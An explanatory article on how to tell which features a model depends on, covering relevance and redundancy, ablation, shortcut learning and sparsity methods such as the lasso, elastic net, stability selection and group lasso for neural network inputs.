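# Feature relevance and sparse models: finding which features a model depends on

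## What does it mean for a feature to matter to a model?

In machine learning, a feature is a measurable property that a model can use to make a prediction. A model that predicts heart disease might use a patient's age, weight and blood pressure as features. The diagnosis it has to predict is called the label. Datasets often contain more features than a model needs, and a trained model may depend on only some of them. Knowing which ones is useful because a model that depends on the wrong features can do well in testing and then fail in use, and its accuracy alone won't explain why.

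Researchers have two main ways of finding out which features matter to a model. They can force the model, or an encoding of its internal activity, to be sparse, so that most of the numbers in it are zero and few features remain to inspect. They can also add noise or misleading cues to the data and check whether the model's predictions follow them. With either method, the answer depends on what "matter" means, and people use the word in several senses.

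A classifier that sorts photographs into cows and camels might be trained on 500 photographs of each animal. Of the cows, 475 stand on grass and 25 on sand, and the numbers are reversed for the camels. The classifier could rely on the animal's shape, which in this example always gives the right answer, or on the ground, which gives the right answer 95% of the time. The numbers are made up, but the example is based on *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which showed that recognition systems handled cows in Alpine pastures correctly but missed or poorly classified cows on a beach.

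### Inputs and internal quantities

Shape and ground are properties of the input, but a neural network also computes features of its own. It passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations. The cow classifier may compute a quantity that rises when the photograph contains grass, and that quantity is a feature too.

Many of a network's individual units (neurons) respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features in patterns across many neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define an internal feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations, often simply a direction, that meets two conditions: its activity predicts the presence of some concept, and changing it changes the behaviour that goes with the concept. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality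 is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, define a feature more broadly as any subspace of a network's internal representation, and require further evidence to establish whether it means anything. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that everyday usage is also ambiguous, because "the grass feature" can refer to the numbers inside the network or to the grass that they represent.

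### Information, use and stability

Three questions about a feature are easy to confuse: whether it carries information about the label, whether this particular model uses it, and whether its link to the label will still hold where people use the model.

Suppose a trained classifier depends entirely on the ground and ignores the animal's shape. Shape carries complete information about the label in every setting, while grass carries somewhat less and its link to the label breaks wherever cows stand on sand.

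A model can use a feature that carries no information. *Wrappers for feature subset selection* (Kohavi and John, 1997) describes a test of the decision-tree program C4.5 on a problem with three relevant and three irrelevant features. Five of the 15 decision points in the resulting tree tested irrelevant features, and the tree's error rate was 24.3%. When C4.5 had only the relevant features, the error rate fell to 11.1%.

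Much of the debate on how to score features confuses the information a feature carries with the model's use of that feature. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from survey data on 25,535 people. They gave the model four features, including age and waist circumference, and withheld body mass index. They then scored all five with two versions of the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides a prediction among the features. The interventional version, which is based on changing a feature, gave body mass index a score of zero. The observational version, which is based on learning a feature's value, gave it a nonzero score because body mass index is correlated with features the model did have.

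*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two underlying questions: how the prediction would change if one forced the feature to a baseline value, and how the expected prediction changes once one observes the feature. The answers agree only when the features are independent of each other. In the cow example, learning that a photograph shows a cow-shaped animal raises the chance that the ground-only classifier will output "cow" from 50% to 95%, since cows mostly stand on grass, but replacing the cow with a camel on the same grass does not change the output.

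Chen and colleagues argue that the right version of the score depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what the bank's model responds to. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares much more about the genes than about any one model. In a simulation with 40 causal genes among 1,000, the observational scores recovered more of the causal ones. This is a fair defence of observational scores, but it also means they cannot show whether a given model uses a feature.

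### Relevance and redundancy

How much information a feature adds depends on which other features are available. *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (John, Kohavi and Pfleger, 1994) therefore distinguishes two degrees of relevance. It defines them relative to the Bayes classifier, an ideal classifier that uses the true probabilities and always picks the most probable label.

A feature X is strongly relevant if removing it alone makes the ideal classifier worse. Formally, P(Y | X, S) differs from P(Y | S) for some values, where Y is the label and S is the set of all the other features. X is weakly relevant if these probabilities are always equal for the full set S but differ for some smaller subset of it, so that X would help if certain other features were missing. Otherwise, X is irrelevant. In the cow example, shape is strongly relevant because no classifier can do better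 than 95% without it. The ground is only weakly relevant because it adds nothing once the shape is known.

Suppose we crop the photographs so that only the ground is visible, and record it as two features: a "grass" flag that is 1 on grass and 0 on sand, and a "sand" flag that is always the opposite. Removing either flag leaves accuracy at 95%, because the other gives the same information, but removing both lowers it to 50%. A test that removes features one at a time can therefore wrongly make both flags look useless.

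Kohavi and John use an example with five yes-or-no features to show that features have to be judged in combination. The label is "yes" when exactly one of X1 and X2 is "yes", X4 is always the opposite of X2, and X5 is always the opposite of X3. X1 is strongly relevant, X2 and X4 are weakly relevant, and X3 and X5 are irrelevant. Under a simpler definition, in which a feature is relevant if knowing it alone changes the odds of the label, none of the five would be relevant, not even X1, which is indispensable.

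A feature is redundant if other features already carry its information about the label. *Theoretical Evaluation of Feature Selection Methods based on Mutual Information* (2016) stresses that redundancy therefore depends on which features one has decided to keep. If the grass flag is kept, the sand flag becomes redundant, and vice versa.

Redundant features can increase a model's error. John and colleagues built a problem in which four features determine the label exactly and a fifth agrees with it 75% of the time. Standard decision-tree programs put the fifth feature at the top of the tree. A search that discarded features step by step reduced the error from 18.8% to zero.

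When two features are nearly identical, chance can decide which one a model relies on. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining, and put every feature in order all at once. If two features are interchangeable, retraining from a different random seed reverses their order half the time. In the paper's survey of 77 public datasets, rankings were unstable in 68%. So "this model uses the grass flag" describes one trained model, and may be false of the next one trained on the same data.

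### Ablation as the test of use

The basic test of whether a model uses a feature is ablation. The experimenter sets one feature, unit or weight in a trained model to zero or to its average, leaves everything else unchanged, and measures how the output changes. For the cow classifier, this could mean painting over the ground in a neutral grey. That should not change the output of a classifier that relies on shape, but it removes the only information used by one that relies on the ground.

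If a linear model's output is β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + b, then setting feature i to its average μᵢ lowers the output by exactly βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ). This amount is also the feature's interventional Shapley value, and it is zero whenever βᵢ is zero.

Ablating a feature tests whether the existing model depends on it, while deleting the feature and retraining tests whether its information is replaceable. For example, a classifier trained on both ground flags might put all its weight on the grass flag. Ablating that flag would make the classifier fail, but a new classifier trained without it would do just as well using the sand flag.

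An experimenter studying a property inside a network first has to locate it, and it may be spread over hundreds of activations. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a grammatical property from the activations, and erased the directions it relied on. They repeated this until no new probe could do better than guessing the most common answer. Before the erasure, a probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for guessing. Erasing this information left BERT's accuracy at predicting words unchanged at 94%, so the model made no measurable use of it at that point in the network. Elazar and colleagues suggest that an earlier layer may already have used it.

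Erasing detailed part-of-speech information, by contrast, cut accuracy from 94% to 12%. Removing that many directions would do some damage whatever they encoded, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions, which cut accuracy to 56%. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test and found the method too destructive to support the conclusion that BERT uses this information, because the random removal did more harm than the targeted one in their run. A gentler method that removed only 45 directions gave a clearer result. Accuracy was 65% after the targeted removal and 94% after the random one. BERT does seem to use parts of speech, though less heavily than the first figures implied. The phrase-boundary result is less vulnerable to this criticism, since an overly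 destructive method would have lowered accuracy, and accuracy did not fall.

Ablation can miss features a model uses when those features are redundant. If a classifier checks two flags but needs only one, its output stays the same when an experimenter ablates either one alone. Ablation may also create inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a cow on a blank grey field, and the model may be reacting partly to the strangeness. And as Joshi and colleagues stress, an ablation supports a claim only about the inputs on which someone ran it.

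### Core features, spurious features and shortcuts

Ablation can show that a classifier depends on grass, but whether that is a mistake depends on where people will use the classifier. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formal definition of a spurious feature. It divides the input into core features, whose distribution given the label, P(x | y), is the same in the training data and the test setting, and spurious features, whose distribution given the label differs between the two. Cows have much the same shape everywhere, but the share of cows on grass is 95% in the training photographs and could be 5% in a dry country. On this definition, whether grass is spurious depends on the test setting. If people only used the classifier on photographs like those it was trained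 on, relying on grass would do limited harm.

Measuring how informative a feature is in the training data does not show whether the feature is superficial. *FiLoRA* (2026) reports that in RAVDESS, a collection of recordings of acted emotions, facial expression features and superficial visual features carried comparable amounts of information about the label.

A shortcut is a learned decision rule that relies on a spurious feature. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, explain why ordinary testing misses shortcuts. Developers usually split one dataset at random into training and test sets, so the misleading link is present in both, and the grass rule scores 95% on the test photographs too. In one of their examples, a network detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned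 to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more pneumonia than others.

One remedy is to report a model's accuracy on the group of examples where it does worst, as well as its average over all the data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) do this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, with one group for each combination of label and spurious feature. The cow data has four groups. The grass rule gets every cow on grass and every camel on sand right and the other two groups entirely wrong, so its average accuracy is 95% and its worst-group accuracy is zero. Real networks are seldom that extreme. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with swapped backgrounds, a standard network reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. The smallest group, waterbirds on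 land, made up only 56 of the 4,795 training images. To use this measure, somebody must already suspect the spurious feature and label the data for it.

### Sparsity and where to impose it

Ablation tests the features of a finished model, and sparsity reduces the number that need testing. The sparsity of a list of numbers is the share that are zero, so a list of 100 numbers with five nonzero entries has a sparsity of 0.95.

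Researchers can impose sparsity in several places. The oldest is the coefficients that a linear model attaches to its inputs, and the standard example is the lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty. *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning* (Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues, 2023) includes a version for neural networks that penalises the weights leading out of each input. Sparsity can also apply to the final layer, which combines a network's internal features into a prediction, or to the activations, so that only a few internal features are active on any one input. A sparse autoencoder does this without changing the original model. It is a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers can also train a network in which most of the weights connecting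 its units are zero.

The usual tool is a penalty, an extra cost that training has to keep low alongside the prediction error. For weights w₁, w₂, … and a strength λ chosen by the researcher, the common ones are:

- L0: λ times the number of nonzero weights.
- L1: λ times the sum of the absolute values, |w₁| + |w₂| + …
- L2: λ times the sum of the squares, w₁² + w₂² + …

L0 counts features directly, L1 also sets some weights exactly to zero, and L2 generally just makes them smaller.

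If a linear model's coefficient for a feature is zero, the model does not use that feature. But a feature the model does use may not help it predict new cases. Kohavi and John discuss FOCUS, an algorithm that searches for the smallest set of features sufficient to determine the label in the training data. Given medical records that include each patient's social security number, FOCUS would keep only that number, because it identifies every patient uniquely. A model trained on it would be nearly useless for new patients.

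## How does a sparsity penalty choose features, and when does it choose wrongly?

The lasso is the simplest model with a sparsity penalty, and statisticians have worked out in detail which features it keeps. *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) introduced it as a compromise between subset selection and ridge regression. Subset selection compares models built on different combinations of features and keeps the best one. That model is easy to interpret, but a small change in the data can produce a very different one. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty, is more stable but keeps every feature. The lasso shrinks the coefficients, as ridge regression does, and also sets some of them to zero.

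For a numerical label y and features x₁ to xₚ, the lasso finds the coefficients that minimise

½ · (mean squared error) + λ(|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |βₚ|),

where the error on each example is y − (β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ). Analysts usually standardise the features first, so that each has mean zero and variance one, and subtract the mean from the label. Otherwise the choice of units would affect the result. A height in millimetres needs a coefficient a thousand times smaller than the same height in metres, so it would incur a thousandth of the penalty.

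With an L0 penalty, finding the minimum generally means searching through subsets of the features, and 30 features have more than a billion subsets. The lasso's objective is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum and a computer can find one quickly. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006) point out in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* that, among penalties that add up powers of |β|, only the first power both produces zeros and keeps the problem convex.

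### Soft-thresholding

When the standardised features are uncorrelated, a short calculation gives the lasso's answer. Let bⱼ be the average of xⱼ times y. This is the feature's covariance with the label, and also its least-squares coefficient, the one it would get without a penalty. If we multiply out the squared error, the terms that mix different features vanish. What remains is a constant plus a separate cost for each feature:

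½(βⱼ − bⱼ)² + λ|βⱼ|.

For positive β, the slope of this cost is β − b + λ, which is zero at β = b − λ. That solution is only positive if b is greater than λ. In the same way, the minimum is at b + λ if b is below −λ. If b lies between −λ and λ, the cost rises in both directions from zero, so the best coefficient is exactly zero. The three cases combine into one formula, which statisticians call soft-thresholding:

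β = sign(b) · max(|b| − λ, 0).

Suppose the least-squares coefficients are 3.0, 0.8 and −0.3, and λ is 0.5. The table compares the lasso with an L2 penalty of ½λΣβ², which divides every coefficient by 1 + λ, and with an L0 penalty, which keeps a least-squares coefficient b unchanged if ½b² is greater than λ and otherwise sets it to zero.

| Least squares | L1 (lasso) | L2 (ridge) | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
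| 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.53 | 0 |
| −0.3 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |

The L2 penalty produces no zeros because its slope, λβ, shrinks toward zero with the coefficient. The slope of the L1 penalty stays at λ however small the coefficient is, so the coefficient of a weak feature shrinks to exactly zero. But the L1 penalty also shrinks the coefficients of strong features by λ, which causes most of the lasso's mistakes.

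Tibshirani uses a picture to explain why the lasso can set coefficients to zero when features are correlated. Penalizing the sum of the absolute coefficients is equivalent to capping it at some budget. With two features, the coefficient pairs within the budget form a square with its corners on the axes. Coefficient pairs with equal error form ellipses around the least-squares solution. The lasso solution is the point where a growing ellipse first touches the square, and this is sometimes a corner, where one coefficient is zero. An L2 budget gives a circle, which has no corners, so it rarely sets a coefficient to exactly zero.

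When features are correlated, the lasso solution has no formula as simple as soft-thresholding, but it still follows a rule about the residual, which is the label minus the model's prediction. In absolute value, the covariance with the residual is exactly λ for every feature in the model and at most λ for every feature outside it. In the table, the strongest feature's covariance with the residual is 3.0 − 2.5 = 0.5. *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* (Zhao and Yu, 2006) uses this rule to work out when the lasso picks the wrong features.

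### The regularisation path and the choice of λ

The regularisation path is the series of models that the lasso produces as λ falls from a large value to zero. In the example above, the model is empty until λ reaches 3.0, when the strongest feature enters. The next enters at 0.8 and the last at 0.3. Each coefficient's path is made of straight segments, and a well-designed algorithm can compute all the paths with about as much computation as one least-squares fit. With correlated features, a coefficient may grow and then shrink as λ falls.

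The order in which features enter the model is a rough guide to their importance, but the analyst still has to choose one λ, usually by cross-validation. The analyst divides the data into, for example, five parts, fits the model on four of them at each of several values of λ, and measures the error on the fifth. After repeating this with each part as the test set, the analyst chooses the λ with the lowest average error.

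Tibshirani used the lasso to predict the level of prostate-specific antigen from eight measurements of men about to have surgery for prostate cancer. With λ chosen by an approximate form of cross-validation, the lasso kept three measurements: the volume of the cancer, the weight of the prostate, and whether the cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles. Tibshirani then refitted the model to 200 resampled versions of the data. The middle 90% of a measurement's coefficients excluded zero only for cancer volume and seminal vesicle invasion, so the evidence for prostate weight was weaker than its selection implied.

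Cross-validation selects the model that predicts best, and that model tends to contain too many features. λ has to be large to keep out features that look useful by chance, but a large λ also shrinks the coefficients of the features that matter. The best λ for prediction is therefore a compromise that lets in some irrelevant features.

In *A Note on the Lasso and Related Procedures in Model Selection*, Leng, Lin and Wahba (2006) calculated how often the λ that gives the best predictions also selects the right features. When only one of d uncorrelated features has a nonzero coefficient in the formula that generated the label, this λ selects that feature and no others with probability 1/(2d), which is 5% for ten features.

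To exclude every unneeded feature, λ must be at least as large as the largest least-squares coefficient among those features, in absolute value. These coefficients are pure estimation error. The true feature's coefficient then shrinks by λ too. This shrinkage does no harm to prediction only if least squares overestimated that coefficient by at least λ. The chance of an overestimate is one half, and the chance that this error is the largest of the d errors is 1/d. In every other case, a smaller λ predicts better but admits an unneeded feature. More data shrinks all the errors by the same proportion, so these chances stay the same.

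Simulations by Leng and colleagues support this. With one true and one unneeded feature, the lasso found the right model in 16% to 27% of datasets, and it did no better with 4,000 samples than with 40. With two true and two unneeded features, it succeeded in 9% to 20%. Its predictions were still good, with an average squared error 46% to 67% of that of least squares. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that, in a setting where the number of features grows with the sample size, the probability of selecting the wrong features approaches 1 at the best λ for prediction, although a larger λ can select the right ones.

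A cross-validated lasso is better evidence about the features it drops than about the ones it keeps. *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression*, a 2008 review, similarly suggests using the lasso to produce a short list of features, then selecting again from that list. Another option is to accept slightly worse predictions for a sparser model. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) took the sparsest model on the path whose accuracy was within 5% of the best.

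### Decoys and the irrepresentable condition

Sometimes no value of λ gives the right features. Zhao and Yu show this with an example in which x₁, x₂ and e are independent, with mean zero and variance one. The label and a third feature are

y = 2x₁ + 3x₂ and x₃ = ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ + ⅓e.

Their version adds noise to y, which does not affect the argument. The third feature also has variance one, since 4/9 + 4/9 + 1/9 = 1. We call it a decoy because it is strongly correlated with the label but redundant, adding nothing once a model has x₁ and x₂.

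If the lasso kept only x₁ and x₂, which are uncorrelated, soft-thresholding would give them coefficients of 2 − λ and 3 − λ for any λ below 2. The residual would then be λx₁ + λx₂, and its covariance with x₃ would be ⅔λ + ⅔λ = 4λ/3. But a feature outside the model can have a covariance of at most λ with the residual, so the lasso has to include the decoy, x₃. Making λ smaller does not help, because 4λ/3 is greater than λ for every positive λ. More data does not help either, because the calculation already uses the exact covariances that an unlimited sample would give.

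Applying the same rule to larger values of λ gives the whole path:

| λ | Features in the model |
|---|---|
| Above 3.33 | None |
| 2.33 to 3.33 | x₃ |
| 0.67 to 2.33 | x₂ and x₃ |
| 0 to 0.67 | x₁, x₂ and x₃ |

The decoy, x₃, enters first because its covariance with the label is 10/3, compared with 3 for x₂ and 2 for x₁. At λ = 1 the model is 0.8x₂ + 1.8x₃, which has the right number of features but the wrong pair. Someone reading this model would conclude that x₃ matters most and x₁ not at all. The decoy's coefficient reaches zero only at λ = 0, where there is no penalty.

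Zhao and Yu trace the problem to shrinkage. Because the penalty shrinks the coefficients of x₁ and x₂, part of the label remains unexplained, and x₃ can explain it with a smaller penalty. A coefficient of 1 on x₃ explains most of what coefficients of ⅔ on x₁ and ⅔ on x₂ would explain together, but the penalty on those two would be a third larger. An L0 penalty does not shrink the coefficients it keeps, and in this example it selects exactly x₁ and x₂ at any λ below about 0.94.

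The general requirement is the irrepresentable condition. For each unneeded feature, it says that

|c · C⁻¹ · s| < 1,

where C is the covariance matrix of the true features, c lists the unneeded feature's covariances with them, and s lists the signs (+1 or −1) of their true coefficients. The product c · C⁻¹ gives the coefficients one would get by predicting the unneeded feature from the true ones. The condition says that these coefficients, after multiplying each by the matching sign, must add up to less than one in absolute value. For x₃ the sum is ⅔ + ⅔ = 4/3, so the condition fails.

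Whether the lasso can drop x₃ depends on the signs of the coefficients. If the label were −2x₁ + 3x₂, the sum would be −⅔ + ⅔ = 0, and the lasso could drop x₃. Zhao and Yu ran both versions with 1,000 samples. With y = 2x₁ + 3x₂, x₃ entered the model first and stayed in the model, but with the sign of the x₁ term reversed, a suitable λ removed it.

They also proved that if the condition holds with some margin, the lasso finds the right features with near certainty, given enough data and a suitable λ. No method of choosing λ can guarantee this when the condition fails.

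The condition holds less often when there are more true features. Zhao and Yu tested it on randomly generated correlation matrices. With 32 features, it held in 83.1% of cases when four were true, but in only 1.3% when 16 were. With 256 features, 64 of them true, it never held in 1,000 attempts. Real data need not resemble random matrices, but these figures give little reason to assume that the condition holds when many correlated features matter. The condition is also hard to check, because it depends on which features are the true ones. It is sure to hold if every correlation between features is smaller than 1/(2q − 1), where q is the number of true features, but few real datasets would meet this limit even for five true features, when it is 1/9.

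Several methods are meant to correct the errors that shrinkage causes. *Quasi-Likelihood and/or Robust Estimation in High Dimensions* (2012) notes that removing small coefficients and refitting the rest can often improve the selection, as can the adaptive lasso, which gives each feature its own penalty based on a first estimate of its coefficient. These methods need much weaker conditions than the lasso. In the decoy example at λ = 0.1, the lasso's coefficients are 1.7, 2.7 and 0.3, so any cutoff between 0.3 and 1.7 removes only the decoy. With real data, the right cutoff is not obvious.

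A more recent method, uniLasso, first fits each feature on its own and preserves the signs of those coefficients in the final model. *Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression* (Chatterjee, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2025) reports that uniLasso often gives sparser models than the lasso, and proves that it finds the true features under assumptions that replace the irrepresentable condition. Because the proof depends on these assumptions, uniLasso does not solve the problem of decoys in general.

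A decoy does the most harm when it is also a spurious feature.

### Near-copies and the elastic net

Two true features can also be so similar that the lasso keeps only one of them. In the cow photographs, for example, the sand flag is minus the grass flag after standardising. Suppose the label is twice the grass flag and λ is 0.5. The lasso then puts a total weight of 1.5 on the two flags, with any weight on sand being negative. Every way of splitting that total, whether all on grass, all on sand or half on each, gives the same predictions and the same penalty.

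Real features are rarely exact copies of each other, so there is usually a single best solution, but small chance variations in the sample can decide which of several similar features it includes. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, describe this as a serious drawback in genetics, where genes in the same biological pathway may be highly correlated and researchers want to find the whole group. They add that the lasso can select no more features than there are samples. A typical gene dataset of the time had thousands of genes and fewer than 100 samples.

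Their alternative, the elastic net, combines the two penalties:

λ(α · Σ|β| + (1 − α) · ½Σβ²),

where α is between 0 and 1 and sets the balance. The L1 part still produces zeros. The L2 part favours an even split between similar features, because squaring makes one large coefficient more expensive than two small ones. For a total weight of 2, the sum of squares is 4 if one feature has all of it and 2 if two features share it equally. In the cow example, an L1 penalty of strength 0.5 together with an L2 penalty of strength 0.5 gives the grass flag a coefficient of 0.6 and the sand flag −0.6.

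Zou and Hastie also prove a bound for features that are similar but not identical. If two features have correlation ρ and coefficients of the same sign, the coefficients differ by at most √(2(1 − ρ))/λ₂ times the sum of the absolute values of the labels, where λ₂ is the strength of the L2 penalty in their scaling. The difference therefore shrinks to zero as ρ approaches one.

The lasso gives a shorter list of features than the elastic net, which is enough if the analyst wants a compact model that predicts well. But a feature may be missing from that list only because a near-copy took its place. The elastic net's longer list shows the group of near-copies, but the weight is spread so thinly across them that each may look unimportant on its own.

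### Stability selection

If small accidents in the data affect which features the lasso keeps, one response is to run it many times on different parts of the data and see which features keep coming back. This is stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed as an addition to any existing selection method. With the lasso it works as follows:

1. Draw a random half of the samples.
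2. Run the lasso on that half over a range of values of λ, and record which features it selects at each value.
3. Repeat this about 100 times, and work out how often each feature appears at each λ.
4. Keep the features whose highest frequency reaches a threshold π, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

Its main attraction is a limit on the number of mistakes. Let p be the number of features, q the average number that the lasso selects from a half-sample over the whole range of λ, and V the number of unneeded features that survive the threshold. Then on average

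E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p).

With 1,000 features, an average of 20 selected and a threshold of 0.9, the limit is an average of 400/(0.8 × 1,000) = 0.5 false selections per analysis. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 raises the limit to 2.

The proof relies on splitting the data into two halves. Suppose the lasso does no worse than random guessing and is equally likely to pick any of the unneeded features. Each unneeded feature then has at most a q/p chance of being in the model for one half. The halves are independent, so its chance of being in both models is at most (q/p)². A feature that appears in 90% of half-samples must appear in both halves of at least 80% of the splits, and in general the share is at least 2π − 1. The probability that an unneeded feature reaches that share is at most (q/p)²/(2π − 1). Adding this up over at most p unneeded features gives the bound.

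Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on data about vitamin B2 production in a bacterium, with 115 samples and the activity of 4,088 genes. To create features that were certain to be useless, they shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples. A lasso with a cross-validated λ included 14 of the shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes to stand out were unshuffled, but the other two unshuffled genes were still hard to tell from noise.

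Further tests used the features of real datasets but generated the labels, so the true features were known. Stability selection made far fewer false selections than cross-validation and found almost as many of the true features. When there are more features than samples, it takes about three times as much computing as tenfold cross-validation. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) introduced a refinement that draws the half-samples in complementary pairs and allows a lower threshold for the same control over features that the lasso rarely selects.

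Near-copies also cause a problem here. If the lasso picks the grass flag in half of the runs and the sand flag in the other half, each has a frequency of 0.5, and a threshold of 0.6 rejects both. Meinshausen and Bühlmann mention counting how often at least one member of a related group appears to get round this, but the analyst has to define the groups.

Decoys are a more basic problem because the error bound assumes that the lasso is equally likely to select any unneeded feature, and it is far more likely to select a decoy than the others. Drawing different samples does not change how the features are correlated, so in the three-feature example, with plenty of data, the lasso would select x₃ in practically every half-sample, and x₃ would look stable.

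*2D Stability Selection* (Nouraie, Zhu and Muller, 2026) measured the effect in a simulation with 100 samples and 1,000 features, including five true features and ten decoys that violated the irrepresentable condition. On average, stability selection picked the decoys in 47% of half-samples and the four weaker true features in 56%. No threshold could reliably separate the two groups.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann had already proposed one remedy, the randomised lasso, which gives each feature a random penalty between λ and some multiple of it on every run. In the three-feature example, doubling the penalty on x₃ alone keeps it out, since its covariance with the residual, 4λ/3, is below its new limit of 2λ. On other runs x₁ or x₂ has the larger penalty and x₃ may get in. At a small λ the true features are selected every time and the decoy only sometimes, so a high threshold on selection frequency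 can separate them. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that this works under weaker conditions than the lasso needs, if the true coefficients are large enough. On the vitamin data, the randomised lasso ranked all six unshuffled genes above every shuffled one.

Nouraie and colleagues instead add random noise to the feature values before each run, at increasing levels. On average, this has the same effect as adding an L2 penalty, so each run is roughly an elastic net. In their simulation, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 reduced the decoys' selection frequency from 47% to 9%. The weaker true features kept frequencies of 54% to 62% at noise levels up to 0.4, but at high levels they were dropped too. An ordinary elastic net without noise excluded the decoys equally well, which suggests that the L2 penalty, rather than the randomness, was responsible.

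The L2 penalty cannot remove every decoy. Nouraie and colleagues prove that, when the true features are uncorrelated, it can remove a decoy like x₃ only if the decoy's covariance with the label is below λ. For x₃ that covariance is 10/3, so removing it needs a λ above 10/3, which removes every other feature as well.

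## How are sparsity penalties applied to the inputs of a neural network?

A linear model has one coefficient per feature, so the lasso can remove a feature by setting its coefficient to zero. In a neural network, each input usually connects to every unit in the first hidden layer, so it may have hundreds of weights. As *Selective Inference in Growth Curve Models* (2026) notes, setting individual weights to zero generally doesn't remove an input, because the input can still affect the output through other paths. For example, in a network with 50 inputs and 100 hidden units, an ordinary L1 penalty might set 95% of the 5,000 first-layer weights to zero. If the remaining 250 weights are spread evenly across the inputs, each input still has five connections.

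### Penalising an input's weights as a group

The group lasso deals with this by penalising all of an input's weights together. Let wⱼ be the list of weights leading out of input j, and let ‖wⱼ‖ be its length, √(wⱼ₁² + wⱼ₂² + …). Training then minimises

prediction error + λ(‖w₁‖ + ‖w₂‖ + … + ‖wₚ‖).

If each input had only one weight, ‖wⱼ‖ would be |wⱼ| and the formula would be the lasso penalty. Without the square root, it would be an L2 penalty, which rarely sets weights to zero.

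The group lasso uses a version of soft-thresholding. In the simplest case, the prediction error is ½‖w − u‖², where u is the list of weights that would fit best without a penalty. The solution is u multiplied by max(1 − λ/‖u‖, 0). With λ = 1, an input's weights of (3, 4), which have length 5, shrink to (2.4, 3.2), while weights of (0.3, 0.4), which have length 0.5, both become zero.

Ordinary gradient descent, which trains a network by small steps that reduce the cost, almost never reaches these exact zeros. If the penalty moves a weight by 0.01 per step and the weight is at 0.003, the next step moves it to −0.007 and the one after moves it back to 0.003. *End-to-end Feature Selection Approach for Learning Skinny Trees* (2023) notes that an earlier proposal to train networks this way does not select features. Proximal gradient descent solves this problem by alternating between a step that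 reduces only the prediction error and the shrinking formula above, which can set a whole group to zero.

The group lasso shares the lasso's main weakness. It shrinks important inputs too much and tends to admit unimportant ones to compensate, as Luo and Halabi (2023) observe in *Sparse-Input Neural Network using Group Concave Regularization*. They propose concave penalties, which level off as a group's weights grow and so shrink strong inputs less.

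The adaptive group lasso tackles the same problem in two stages. The first stage is an ordinary group lasso, which gives a first estimate ŵⱼ of each input's weights. The second stage uses the penalty

λ(‖w₁‖/‖ŵ₁‖^γ + … + ‖wₚ‖/‖ŵₚ‖^γ),

where γ is a positive number that the researcher chooses. With γ = 2, an input whose first estimate has length 5 gets a penalty of λ/25, while one with length 0.1 gets a penalty of 100λ. If the first estimate is zero, the penalty is infinite and the input cannot return, so the first stage must not drop anything important.

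Dinh and Ho introduced this method to neural networks in 2020 and proved that it is selection-consistent for a wide class of networks with smooth activation functions, meaning that the probability of selecting exactly the right inputs approaches 1 as the amount of data grows. The proof assumes that a network of the same form generated the data, and it applies to the best solution to the penalised problem, which training may not find.

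### Rescaling and local minima

If all of an input's first-layer weights are zero, the network cannot use that input. The size of nonzero weights is much less informative, because later layers can cancel it out. Consider a network with two hidden units of the common ReLU type, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise:

output = 0.1 · ReLU(10x₁) + 10 · ReLU(0.1x₂).

The network 0.1·ReLU(10x₁) + 10·ReLU(0.1x₂) equals ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), so the two inputs have exactly the same influence. But their first-layer weights are 10 and 0.1, so a ranking by weight size would put x₁ far ahead. Both versions of the group lasso in Cherepanova and colleagues' benchmark rank inputs this way.

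Rescaling can also make the penalty ineffective. In a ReLU network, halving the first layer's weights and biases and doubling the second layer's weights leaves every prediction unchanged but halves the group lasso penalty. Repeating this would shrink the penalty toward zero without removing any inputs. The later layers' weights therefore need to be limited too, for example with an L2 penalty.

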